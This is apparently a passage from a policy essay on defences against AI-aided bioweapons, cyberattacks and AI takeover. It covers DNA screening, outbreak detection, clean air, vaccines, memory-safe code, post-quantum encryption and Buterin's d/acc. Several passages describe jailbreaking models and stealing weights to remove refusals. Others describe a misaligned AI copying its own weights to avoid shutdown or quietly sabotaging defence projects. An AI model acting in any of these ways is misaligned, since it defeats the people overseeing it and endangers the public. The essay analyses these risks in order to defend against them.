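Screening against lists can also miss new designs. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recounts how researchers used open-source protein-design software to produce variants that screening tools did not reliably catch, then helped to patch the gap. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that efforts to add new sequences could quickly fall behind. The long-term aim is software that recognises what a previously unseen sequence would do.

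Even perfect screening would miss people who do not buy DNA. Some can grow biological material themselves, and a government can build its own supply. Screening is therefore most useful against people with little skill or money, who are also the people AI might help the most.

### RAND's nine measures

Guerra was lead author of an August 2026 RAND study on how to stop a much larger disaster than the one in the experts' survey. It considered only events at least about ten times as severe as COVID-19, and concentrated on preventing a release. The study's nine measures have four aims, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*: controlling dangerous information, making materials harder to get, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring attackers.

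RAND divided potential attackers into six types, from an individual or small group with few resources to a state nearly as advanced as the United States. Access controls may stop the individual but will mostly fail against a state, which has more to lose and is easier to deter. Police and suppliers can disrupt an ideologically driven group, but threats may not deter it. RAND therefore recommends several overlapping measures and doesn't rank one above the rest.

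One proposal is for AI companies, DNA suppliers and the government to compare information they already have. An AI company might notice a strange series of questions, and a DNA supplier might notice an unusual order. Each might dismiss what it saw, but comparing the two might reveal a pattern. ScholarPeer reports that several of the nine measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and that the hardest would take more than four years to build.

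RAND also treats preparation for outbreaks as a deterrent. A government has less reason to use a biological weapon if it expects its enemy to detect the outbreak quickly, trace it and contain it. Guerra thinks countries have to show publicly that they can do this, by responding fast to natural outbreaks.

Deterrence would improve on the main existing treaty. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention while expanding a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of scientists, and the convention's support unit still has only four staff, according to Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*. But deterrence assumes an attacker who wants to survive and to gain something. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to bring about the end of the world. Defending against such a group requires blocking its attack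 or limiting the damage afterwards.

### Finding an unknown disease

Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, whereas ordinary medical tests check for a particular germ. Analysts can therefore use it to detect a previously unknown virus, or one that is quickly becoming more common. Sewage is a convenient sample because it combines waste from thousands of people, none of whom has to see a doctor.

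The disadvantage is that nearly all the fragments come from harmless things. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, calculates how much sequencing the United States would need to catch a "silent" pathogen, which infects much of the population before anyone has symptoms. It recommends reading 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft waste at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer ones from nasal samples given by 10,000 volunteers. If one fragment in a billion came from the pathogen, the airport samples would contain about 145 of the pathogen's fragments each day.

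How much earlier sequencing detects an outbreak depends on how fast the disease spreads. Suppose sequencing detects a disease once 0.1% of people have caught it, and doctors would have noticed it at 1%. The number of infections doubles about 3.3 times in between. If it doubles every three days, the warning comes about ten days earlier, which helps but leaves little time to make countermeasures. If it doubles every 20 days, the warning comes more than two months earlier. Sequencing is therefore most valuable against diseases that spread slowly and without obvious symptoms, which hospitals are worst at noticing.

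Public health agencies already do some monitoring for new pathogens. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes mSCAPE, a programme led by the UK Health Security Agency that analyses genetic material in samples to detect and track emerging pathogens. It was not set up to look for AI-designed viruses, but it can detect pathogens without anyone specifying exactly which ones to look for. An alarm is useful only if officials believe it and act on it.

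### Clean air and ultraviolet light

Many of the worst diseases spread through indoor air. A filter catches the particles that carry a pathogen, while ultraviolet light damages the pathogen so it cannot infect anyone. Engineers compare the two by their equivalent air changes per hour. A filter or lamp that provides 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour removes as much live pathogen as replacing all the air in the room two and a half times an hour.

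Patel and colleagues recommend that level for every vital workplace, meaning those that keep services such as food, water and power running. A room of 50 cubic metres would need 125 cubic metres of clean air an hour, which a single household air purifier can often supply. They set their targets with the Wells–Riley model, which engineers use to estimate infections indoors. If people in a room breathe in *D* infectious doses on average, the chance that any one of them becomes infected is

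*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*D*)

If *D* is 0.2, doubling the supply of clean air halves the dose and nearly halves the risk, from 18% to 9.5%. If *D* is 2, it cuts the risk only from 86% to 63%. Clean air therefore works well in a large office but much less well in a crowded room where people sit for hours near someone very infectious.

Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the outer layer of dead skin or the film of tears on the eye, so lamps can shine into a room while people are using it. Conventional germicidal lamps have to point away from people. In 2022, Eadie and colleagues continuously released bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-ultraviolet lamps reduced the bacteria in the air by more than 90%. Researchers still need to establish how much they reduce disease in ordinary buildings, and to deal with the small amounts of ozone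 the lamps produce.

Trials in real buildings are harder because people also catch diseases elsewhere. Shoubridge and colleagues tested conventional germicidal ultraviolet in four Australian care homes and reported in 2025 that it had not significantly reduced respiratory infections on their main measure, although a further analysis suggested a modest benefit. This result is compatible with the chamber experiment, because residents could still infect each other in places the lamps did not cover. But it means that a 90% reduction in airborne bacteria can't be expected to reduce illness by 90%.

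Once installed, air-cleaning equipment protects people from diseases that no one has detected yet, and they don't have to cooperate. The Wells–Riley model leaves out this advantage.

### Respirators

A respirator fits tightly and filters the air a person breathes in. Patel and colleagues prefer a reusable, flexible kind that covers the nose and mouth and also filters the air breathed out. Suppose each filter reduces the amount of pathogen passing through it tenfold. In the crowded room where *D* was 2, a respirator would lower the wearer's risk from 86% to 18%. If the infectious person wore one too, the risk would fall to about 2%.

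Most evidence from large populations is about simpler masks. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues raised mask-wearing from 13% of people to 42%. Symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%, and by 11% in villages given surgical masks. Most people still went without a mask, so the result mainly shows the effect of a campaign to promote masks. Someone who wears a good respirator for a whole shift should do much better, but nobody has tested that in a pandemic as severe as the ones RAND considers.

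Patel and colleagues assume that the government acts quickly and the public widely cooperates, so that they can judge the equipment separately from people's behaviour. They call their analysis neither precise nor conclusive. They suggest that governments stockpile enough respirators for the vital workforce, which is much cheaper than equipping everyone and might prevent food and power failures that would add to the deaths. They also consider a pathogen that grows and persists in the environment. People would then need sealed suits and filtered shelters, but for now the paper recommends only prototypes and basic research on these.

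### Faster vaccines

Makers of traditional vaccines often have to develop a new manufacturing process for each disease. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine carries instructions for making one piece of the pathogen, which the body learns to recognise. To target a new disease, a company changes the instructions and keeps most of the manufacturing process. This let Moderna design its COVID-19 vaccine in days. In the company's trial of about 30,000 people, the vaccine prevented about 94% of symptomatic cases.

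The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international funder of vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready for initial use within 100 days of identifying a new threat. It supports prototype vaccines for virus families that are likely to cause outbreaks, so that much of the testing is done before one starts. Guerra cites CEPI's fast-track funding for a vaccine during the Ebola outbreak in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example of the response that might deter attackers. The United States, by contrast, has cut some of its vaccine development. In August 2025, its health department announced the end of 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

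A fast platform also doesn't guarantee a vaccine that works. After four decades, researchers still have no effective vaccine against HIV, and someone who designed a pathogen could try to make it similarly hard to vaccinate against. A vaccine is the best hope of ending a pandemic, but people need some other protection until one arrives.

### How the layers add up

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Take an invented disease with a reproduction number of 6. Suppose that clean air halves transmission, masks prevent 60% of what remains, and early isolation of infected people prevents 30% of what remains after that. The number falls from 6 to 3, then to 1.2, then to 0.84:

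6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.84

If each round of infection takes five days, the growth of the outbreak looks like this:

| Defences in place | Reproduction number | Time for new infections per round to go from 100 to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 26 days |
| Clean air | 3 | 42 days |
| Clean air and isolation | 2.1 | 62 days |
| Masks and isolation | 1.68 | 89 days |
| Clean air and masks | 1.2 | 253 days |
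| All three | 0.84 | Never |

Only clean air, masks and isolation together stop the disease. Without isolation, the weakest of the three, the outbreak grows instead of shrinking. But using only some of these defences is still very useful because it gives vaccine makers time. If a vaccine took 100 days, it would arrive far too late for a country with no other defences, but with more than five months to spare for one with clean air and masks.

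The multiplication assumes that each defence works equally well whatever else is in place, which is optimistic. People who refuse masks may also refuse to isolate, so both defences could fail together. Cleaning the air does little to protect a couple who share a bed from each other's infections. The disease might also spread through water or insects, in which case filters and masks would hardly help.

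### Will AI make biological risk worse before it makes it better?

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that AI will increase the risk of extinction from engineered pandemics before it reduces it, contrary to those who want superintelligence soon for protection. AI models can refuse to help make weapons, but users can jailbreak them, and some competitor will probably have a less careful model. The more serious problem is that AI speeds up biology as a whole. According to the essay, nobody today, however skilled, knows how to make a pathogen that would kill everyone. If AI fits a century of progress into ten years, someone may know by 2036, even if no AI ever answers a question about weapons.

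On this view, AI removes the danger only when it can control what everyone does with biology, so the dangerous period is short only if AI goes from useful to all-powerful very fast. That leaves the least time to solve alignment, so reducing biological risk this way raises the risk of AI takeover.

One reader objected that the essay assumes AI speeds up dangerous research but not the means of managing it. In computer security, a short head start lets defenders fix the flaws a new model can find before attackers use them. Another reader thought that governments and developers could steer AI towards monitoring and defence, which might gain a lot of time, if not an unlimited amount. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) similarly calls for at least as much attention to how AI can provide more solutions as to how it threatens biosecurity.

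Immunising a billion people takes far longer than patching a billion computers, which a company can do overnight. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI speeds up attack much more than defence, because the physical equipment that protects people does not improve as fast as computing. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of a 2025 RAND analysis, finds only one advantage for defenders, which is that governments and companies have more money, equipment and knowledge than attackers working in secret. Cheaper technology could reduce that advantage.

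The essay goes too far when it says the offence–defence balance is irrelevant. New knowledge may raise the chance of a terrible pathogen above zero, but how many people then die depends on the defences already in place. The essay's argument is a good reason not to rush superintelligence for the sake of biosecurity, and an even better reason to install filters and stockpile respirators now, while the most dangerous knowledge still doesn't exist.

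### Defences that could help attackers

Respirators, air filters and sewage sequencing are passive defences. An attacker could learn almost nothing from them, although sequencing data could raise privacy concerns. They could backfire mainly by protecting an aggressor. The Soviet weapons programme stockpiled vaccines for the country's own people, which would have made it safer to use a contagious weapon against others.

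Research on pathogens is much more dangerous. Scientists collect data on how easily viruses spread and how deadly they are to make vaccines and respond to outbreaks, but an AI trained on the same data could help design a worse virus. Guerra proposes tiered access, so that legitimate scientists could use the most sensitive data while most biological data stayed open. She told Axios that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed.

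A recent result suggests this could change quickly. In August 2026, researchers reported in *Science* that AI had designed working viruses that were new to science. According to Scientific American, the viruses infect only *E. coli* bacteria, are more than 90% similar to known viruses, and came from a model that was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. Viruses like these could become useful medicines, but the precautions were largely voluntary, and a group that wanted to cause harm could leave them out. Elite scientists still had to make and test hundreds of designs, and Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) notes that this manual work is a barrier to anyone planning a weapon.

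Automated laboratories could lower that barrier. NTI's *Risky Business* says that cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions and robots do the experiments, remove the need for years of hands-on training, and that fully automated research may be possible within a decade. If so, the novices in the Active Site trial would no longer need manual skill. Such laboratories would also speed up vaccine research, but their owners would have to build in the checks that human technicians now provide. Cheaper DNA synthesis also lowers the barrier and speeds up vaccine research, which makes reliable screening more important.

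Accidents could also become more common. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring more people into ambitious biology, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but lack safety staff. A funder that expands work on live pathogens to develop new vaccines could therefore increase the risk it hopes to reduce.

### Which defences could be ready soon?

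Governments could buy respirators and portable air cleaners within months if they order them before an outbreak raises demand. AI companies and DNA suppliers could start sharing warnings in about the same time, and health agencies could add airports to existing sequencing programmes. A screening law might take a year or two to pass and enforce, and it might take longer for enough countries to adopt similar laws.

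A national detection system, spare vaccine factories and standing networks for clinical trials would probably take several years to set up. Far-ultraviolet lamps in most public buildings could take a decade, because regulators need evidence of long-term safety, manufacturers need to expand and owners need a reason to pay. Better ventilation faces similar delays, since most buildings last much longer than ten years. Vaccines that work against whole families of viruses and shelters against an environmental pathogen still need research, so they may take longer than a decade.

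If the critical period begins in 2027 or 2028, equipment that governments can buy now will provide most of the protection at first. The slower projects would still be worth starting, because the danger of misuse would continue.

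## Can secure software and stronger encryption keep AI out of critical systems?

Computer security is one of the few protections that could improve a lot even if the critical period begins within a year or two, because computers can be patched much faster than people can be immunised. Better security would help against both misuse and AI takeover, since human attackers and misaligned AI could gain much the same things by hacking.

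### What could an attacker gain?

One target is infrastructure. In December 2015, hackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. To kill huge numbers of people, an attacker would probably have to keep power or water off for weeks across a whole country, for example by wrecking equipment that takes months to replace.

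Stealing a model's weights may be more dangerous. A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals to help with weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts judged that safeguards could remove most of the epidemic risk that AI adds, but they assumed that the best models' weights would stay private. A misaligned AI might also copy its own weights to computers where its developer could not switch it off.

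Hacking can also provide money and computing power. North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. An AI with that much money could rent data centres or pay people to do laboratory work. A frontier model would need more powerful hardware than a few hijacked laptops to run.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A misaligned AI would need the same hacking skill, though the incident is not evidence that the models were seeking power.

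### Memory-safe languages

Many programs that run critical systems are written in C or C++, which leave the programmer to manage memory. Suppose a program sets aside space for 200 characters and someone sends 300. The extra 100 may overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which could include the address of the next instruction. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the computer run their own code.

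Memory-safe languages prevent memory errors. Rust's compiler, for example, rejects most programs that could misuse memory and adds checks that stop a program if it tries to write outside its allotted memory. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each found that about 70% of their serious security flaws were memory errors. In Android, Google's phone software, the share fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 after Google began writing most new code in memory-safe languages.

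The difficulty is the enormous amount of old code, but AI has made replacing it much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of about $120,000. The engineer who led that work estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. The software in old industrial equipment will be harder to replace, because the equipment's owners may have no good tests to show whether the new version behaves like the old one.

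Rust doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. The Log4Shell flaw of 2021 was in a library written in Java, which is also memory-safe, and it let attackers take over servers by getting them to record a line of text. Rust programmers can also switch off some of the compiler's checks in sections marked "unsafe", and a hasty translation may use many such sections. An AI that rewrites a bank's software could also hide a flaw in it.

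### Formal verification

Formal verification can catch logical mistakes, including ones that somebody planted. Engineers first write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the program should do. They then prove that the code meets the specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof.

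The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer separate from one another. In 2009, its developers proved that about 8,700 lines of its C code met their specification. The proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. The US military's research agency later put seL4 on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers access to part of the onboard computer, but they could not reach the flight controls.

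At the same effort per line, verifying a program the size of Bun would take more than 1,200 person-years. AI should reduce this greatly, since it can now write computer-checked proofs of famous theorems. An untrusted AI could do the work, because the checker rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it. People would still have to check that the specification described what they wanted.

A specification can easily leave something out. Researchers had proved that the procedure for joining a protected Wi-Fi network was secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a way to make a device reinstall an old key, which exposed its traffic. The proof was correct, but it did not cover when a device should install a key. Proofs about software also usually assume that the hardware works as described. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, used a speed-up built into most modern processors to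 read secrets from programs with no bugs.

A proof that software is secure also can't stop an employee from being fooled. In 2024, a worker at the engineering company Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake, computer-generated colleagues, and the payment system presumably worked as designed.

### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Public-key encryption lets strangers communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a secret. In RSA, one of the most widely used schemes, the public key contains the product of two large secret primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that anyone can easily check a proposed prime by dividing the product by it.

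A large enough quantum computer could find the primes quickly using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. Post-quantum encryption runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. The main standards chosen by NIST, the US standards agency, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Roughly speaking, an attacker would have to find the grid point nearest to a given position to break the encryption.

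The move to post-quantum encryption is urgent partly because spies can copy encrypted data now and unlock it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) believes that adversaries are already doing this, as Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the deadline as an inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, changing the encryption takes *y* years, and attackers can break the old encryption in *z* years. Some of the data will be exposed if

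*x* + *y* > *z*

If hospital records must stay private for 20 years and a hospital needs five years to change its systems, it has a problem if the old encryption fails within 25 years. For a power station, the required period of secrecy is close to zero, because a command to open a valve doesn't need to stay secret. The station needs a reliable digital signature, a cryptographic proof of who sent the command. Computers also use signatures to recognise genuine software updates, so breaking them could let attackers spread malicious code through the update system.

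Better encryption does not protect a computer that an attacker already controls. The computer has to decrypt a message to display it, and usually has to decrypt a model's weights to run the model. Anyone who takes over the computer at that moment can read the decrypted data without breaking the encryption.

### AI makes both attack and defence cheaper

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave it to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure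 how much the model improved on existing ways of finding them.

The head start was short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare and that attacks on hospitals and water treatment plants would become cheaper, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products, but their own models are a large part of the danger they describe. By September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that the company would at first limit the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of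 IPOs* (2026) reports.

After a defender finds a flaw, someone must write, test and release a fix, and each owner must install it to be protected. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what was wrong. Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry malware used that flaw to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts because many computers still lacked the fix.

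Suppose every unrepaired computer has the same chance of receiving the repair each day, and the average wait is *w* days. The share still vulnerable after *t* days is

*e*^(−*t*/*w*)

| | Attackers need 30 days | Attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 30 days | 37% still vulnerable | 97% still vulnerable |
| Average wait of 3 days | Less than 0.01% | 72% |

This makes Epoch AI's finding worrying. If AI improves exploitation more than discovery, it helps attackers most in the days after a patch is released, when they already know where to look. Installing patches faster helps a great deal, but 72% is still a bad result, so critical systems also need barriers that hold when one program fails.

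Finding and repairing software flaws may become more valuable. In a 2017 RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart examined a private collection of secret flaws and estimated that other people discovered about 5.7% of them in a year. Repairing a randomly chosen flaw therefore seldom deprived an attacker of one. If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so repairing them first would do more good. Vitalik Buterin, among others, expects defenders to benefit most in the long run, but that depends on getting repairs onto old machines that nobody updates.

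### Is faster progress in cryptography safe?

AI has also become good at attacking the mathematics behind encryption. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits, apparently without AI, although Scientific American mentions conflicting reports from Devin, Cognition's own AI. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that his run took ten days and about as much computing as 30 graphics chips do in a year.

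These records came from running a known method more efficiently. Current RSA keys have at least 2,048 bits, and the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that breaking one would be about 35 billion times harder than breaking the 896-bit number. That would take roughly a trillion GPU-years, or a million years on a million chips. By the same formula, a 1,024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to break than the 896-bit number, so around 11,000 chips could break one in a month. Anyone still using such keys should replace them. Nadia Heninger, who helped set the 2020 record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are necessary for updating recommended key sizes.

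A new mathematical method would be much more serious, because it could make those extrapolations useless. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat. They did not name the affected schemes or publish their methods. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

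The NSA had asked AI companies to pause this research. Intelligence officials fear, among other things, that China could steal the results. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports, citing Reuters' sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company did. The joint statement announced restricted access to the findings, tighter security and new safeguards against customers using the models for such attacks, but no pause. Reuters also reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a right to see significant findings first.

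Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that encryption becomes trustworthy by surviving attacks (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

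The benefit of using AI to find attacks on cryptography depends on whether anyone uses the scheme under attack. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Mythos Preview spent about 60 hours developing an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic says the attack significantly weakens HAWK but affects no system in use. Finding the weakness before HAWK became a standard was almost entirely beneficial. A practical attack on RSA, which is widely used, would endanger everyone who had not yet switched to another system, and a spy could steal it.

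Even so, if the research paused, defenders would not know how quickly they had to switch to new encryption, and a rival might find the same weakness in secret. Giving the NSA the first look is also a problem, because the agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. It knew about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years and told Microsoft only after losing control of its hacking tools. The most defensible policy is to publish attacks on schemes that nobody uses yet, and to keep looking for attacks on deployed ones but withhold the methods until most users have switched. AI companies would then have to secure their findings at least as well as their model weights.

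Research that builds new encryption schemes is safer than research that attacks existing ones. It gives users alternatives to switch to, and some of it may have other uses, such as verifying agreements about AI through zero-knowledge proofs. But builders still need people to attack their designs. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, the kind NIST's main standards use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, calculated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of those standards this way. The attack becomes relatively better as one dimension of the scheme grows, but the standards fix that dimension at 256. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG nevertheless expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the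 move to post-quantum cryptography, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and making each scheme easy to replace. Other results in Anthropic's paper strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at finding weaknesses in encryption at about the best possible time, because the world is already choosing new schemes. The timing would not help if AI undermined all the hard mathematical problems that public-key encryption could use. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, stresses that nobody has proved these problems are hard. If AI could solve them all, people could still encrypt data with keys they had shared in advance, but strangers could no longer set up a secure connection over the internet. Banks and power companies might have to deliver keys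 by courier.

Quantum computing would help attackers. *Is RSA broken?* cites a 2025 estimate by Craig Gidney of Google that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break RSA-2048. The largest number it lists as factored with Shor's method on real hardware is 21. Faster progress on quantum computers would increase the danger much more before users have changed their encryption than afterwards. Adopting post-quantum encryption before such machines arrive is a clear case of differential technology development.

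### How soon could critical systems be ready?

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. NIST, by contrast, will discourage the older public-key schemes from 2030 and disallow them from 2035. Other organisations could meet the 2027 date for websites and phones, which update automatically, but many industrial controllers stay in service for 20 years and some cannot run the new schemes.

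If the critical period begins in 2027 or 2028, the most useful work is therefore fairly routine. Hospitals and utilities can install security fixes within days, disconnect equipment that doesn't need the internet, require physical security keys as well as passwords, and practise operating their systems by hand, as the Ukrainian engineers did. AI companies can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold their models' weights, so that a thief would need months to copy them.

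A ten-year pause would give programmers time to replace most of the C and C++ in critical systems and verify the small parts that everything else depends on, such as operating-system cores and encryption libraries. AI can speed up most of this work, but replacing the old controllers in water plants would still require money, spare parts and a visit to each plant.

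## Would these defences hold against a superintelligence?

Air filters and software patches work best against attackers with limited skill, time and money. A misaligned superintelligence might have none of those limits, and people might have asked it to design the defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks good defences could still leave a superintelligence far from certain to win. Several AI safety researchers doubt this and have explained why in detail.

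### What d/acc adds to differential technology development

Buterin (2023) argued in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that profit-seeking alone will not find the right direction. He called his programme d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It covers physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Information defence helps people recognise lies and manipulation. Community Notes, for example, lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts.

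A d/acc technology also has to work without giving more power to a central authority. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) contrasts such technologies with Bostrom's imagined "freedom tag", a collar that everyone wears, with cameras and microphones that let AI watch for dangerous projects. The tags might stop more bioterrorists than air filters would, but whoever ran the system could oppress everyone else, and an AI that took it over would gain the same power. Buterin also thinks easy defence supports free societies, because people who can protect themselves have less need for a strong ruler.

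The drawback is that millions of separate owners have to pay for their own protection. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) pointed out that safety is often undersupplied and that Buterin had not said how to correct this. In January 2025, Buterin suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Liability could improve security against misuse and smaller incidents, but it gives owners less reason to prepare for an AI takeover, because the courts might not survive to enforce it.

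He also conceded that short AI timelines were the strongest objection to his programme. If AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up defences is not enough, and people also have to slow down AI. If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He called both measures stopgaps, because work that needs a supercomputer today may need only a laptop five years later. People would have to use the delay to install defences.

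### Disease, hacking and persuasion

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 controls the world by 2030. It silently spreads a dozen pathogens through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so he thinks people would have far better defences by then and an attempt to kill everyone would be "far from a slam-dunk".

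For disease, he guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, that makes

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Buterin estimates that these protections together would cut transmission 10- to 20-fold. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, has a reproduction number of about 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut would bring it to 1 or below, but a tenfold cut would leave it spreading. He assumes that nearly everyone gets these protections. He thinks this is realistic in a world where the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, because the second-strongest AI could at least install lamps, sensors and filters. Constant sequencing would make it hard for a pathogen to infect almost everyone unnoticed.

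Buterin expects defenders to win at computer security eventually, because developers with tools as good as the attackers' can search their own code for flaws before they release it. He expects flaws to survive in unimportant software and in programs whose purpose is hard to specify, but not in the systems that keep people alive. That seems too optimistic about hospitals, where even the rules for who may change a prescription are complicated. He also argues that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code, they would be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. This is a good argument that secure code is possible, but in the scenario those copies work for the attacker.

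Persuasion could make the other defences useless. An AI might convince people that they didn't need protection, or that anyone who built defences was a criminal. Buterin recommends more varied sources of information, so that nobody can mislead everyone at once, and a personal AI that runs on each user's own device and is loyal to them. The Taiwanese app Message Checker already scans messages on people's phones. Buterin hopes that a person helped by a slightly weaker AI could resist a superintelligent persuader. He admits universal adoption would be very difficult within a few years, so he would start with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

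### What if every superintelligence is misaligned?

Buterin's argument holds only if at least one trustworthy AI is close to the frontier, people deploy the defences before the critical period, and the attacker needs physical means, such as pathogens or robots, that take time to prepare.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that in the scenario he co-wrote, people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He imagines that the first superintelligences are all misaligned, and that the companies that have them merge with their rivals or drive those rivals out of business. Amazing technologies still appear, but misaligned AIs develop nearly all of them.

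Such an AI could undermine defence without refusing to work on it. Kokotajlo imagines it funding many impressive projects while quietly neglecting the few that could stop it. He compares this with OpenAI, which he thinks does too little to prevent its leaders from gaining unaccountable power. Few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about what the company should do. Another commenter suggests that the AI could sabotage defences more actively, by supplying filters that block every virus except the one it plans to use.

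Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks people could notice such sabotage. A company could ask an early AI for its 50 best ideas for defence and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI missed an excellent idea, its developers would have some evidence of sabotage and could try to train the behaviour away. Davidson doubts a company would make this much effort. Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, thought the effort would have a substantial effect if the whole company supported it. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company where everyone distrusted the AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried.

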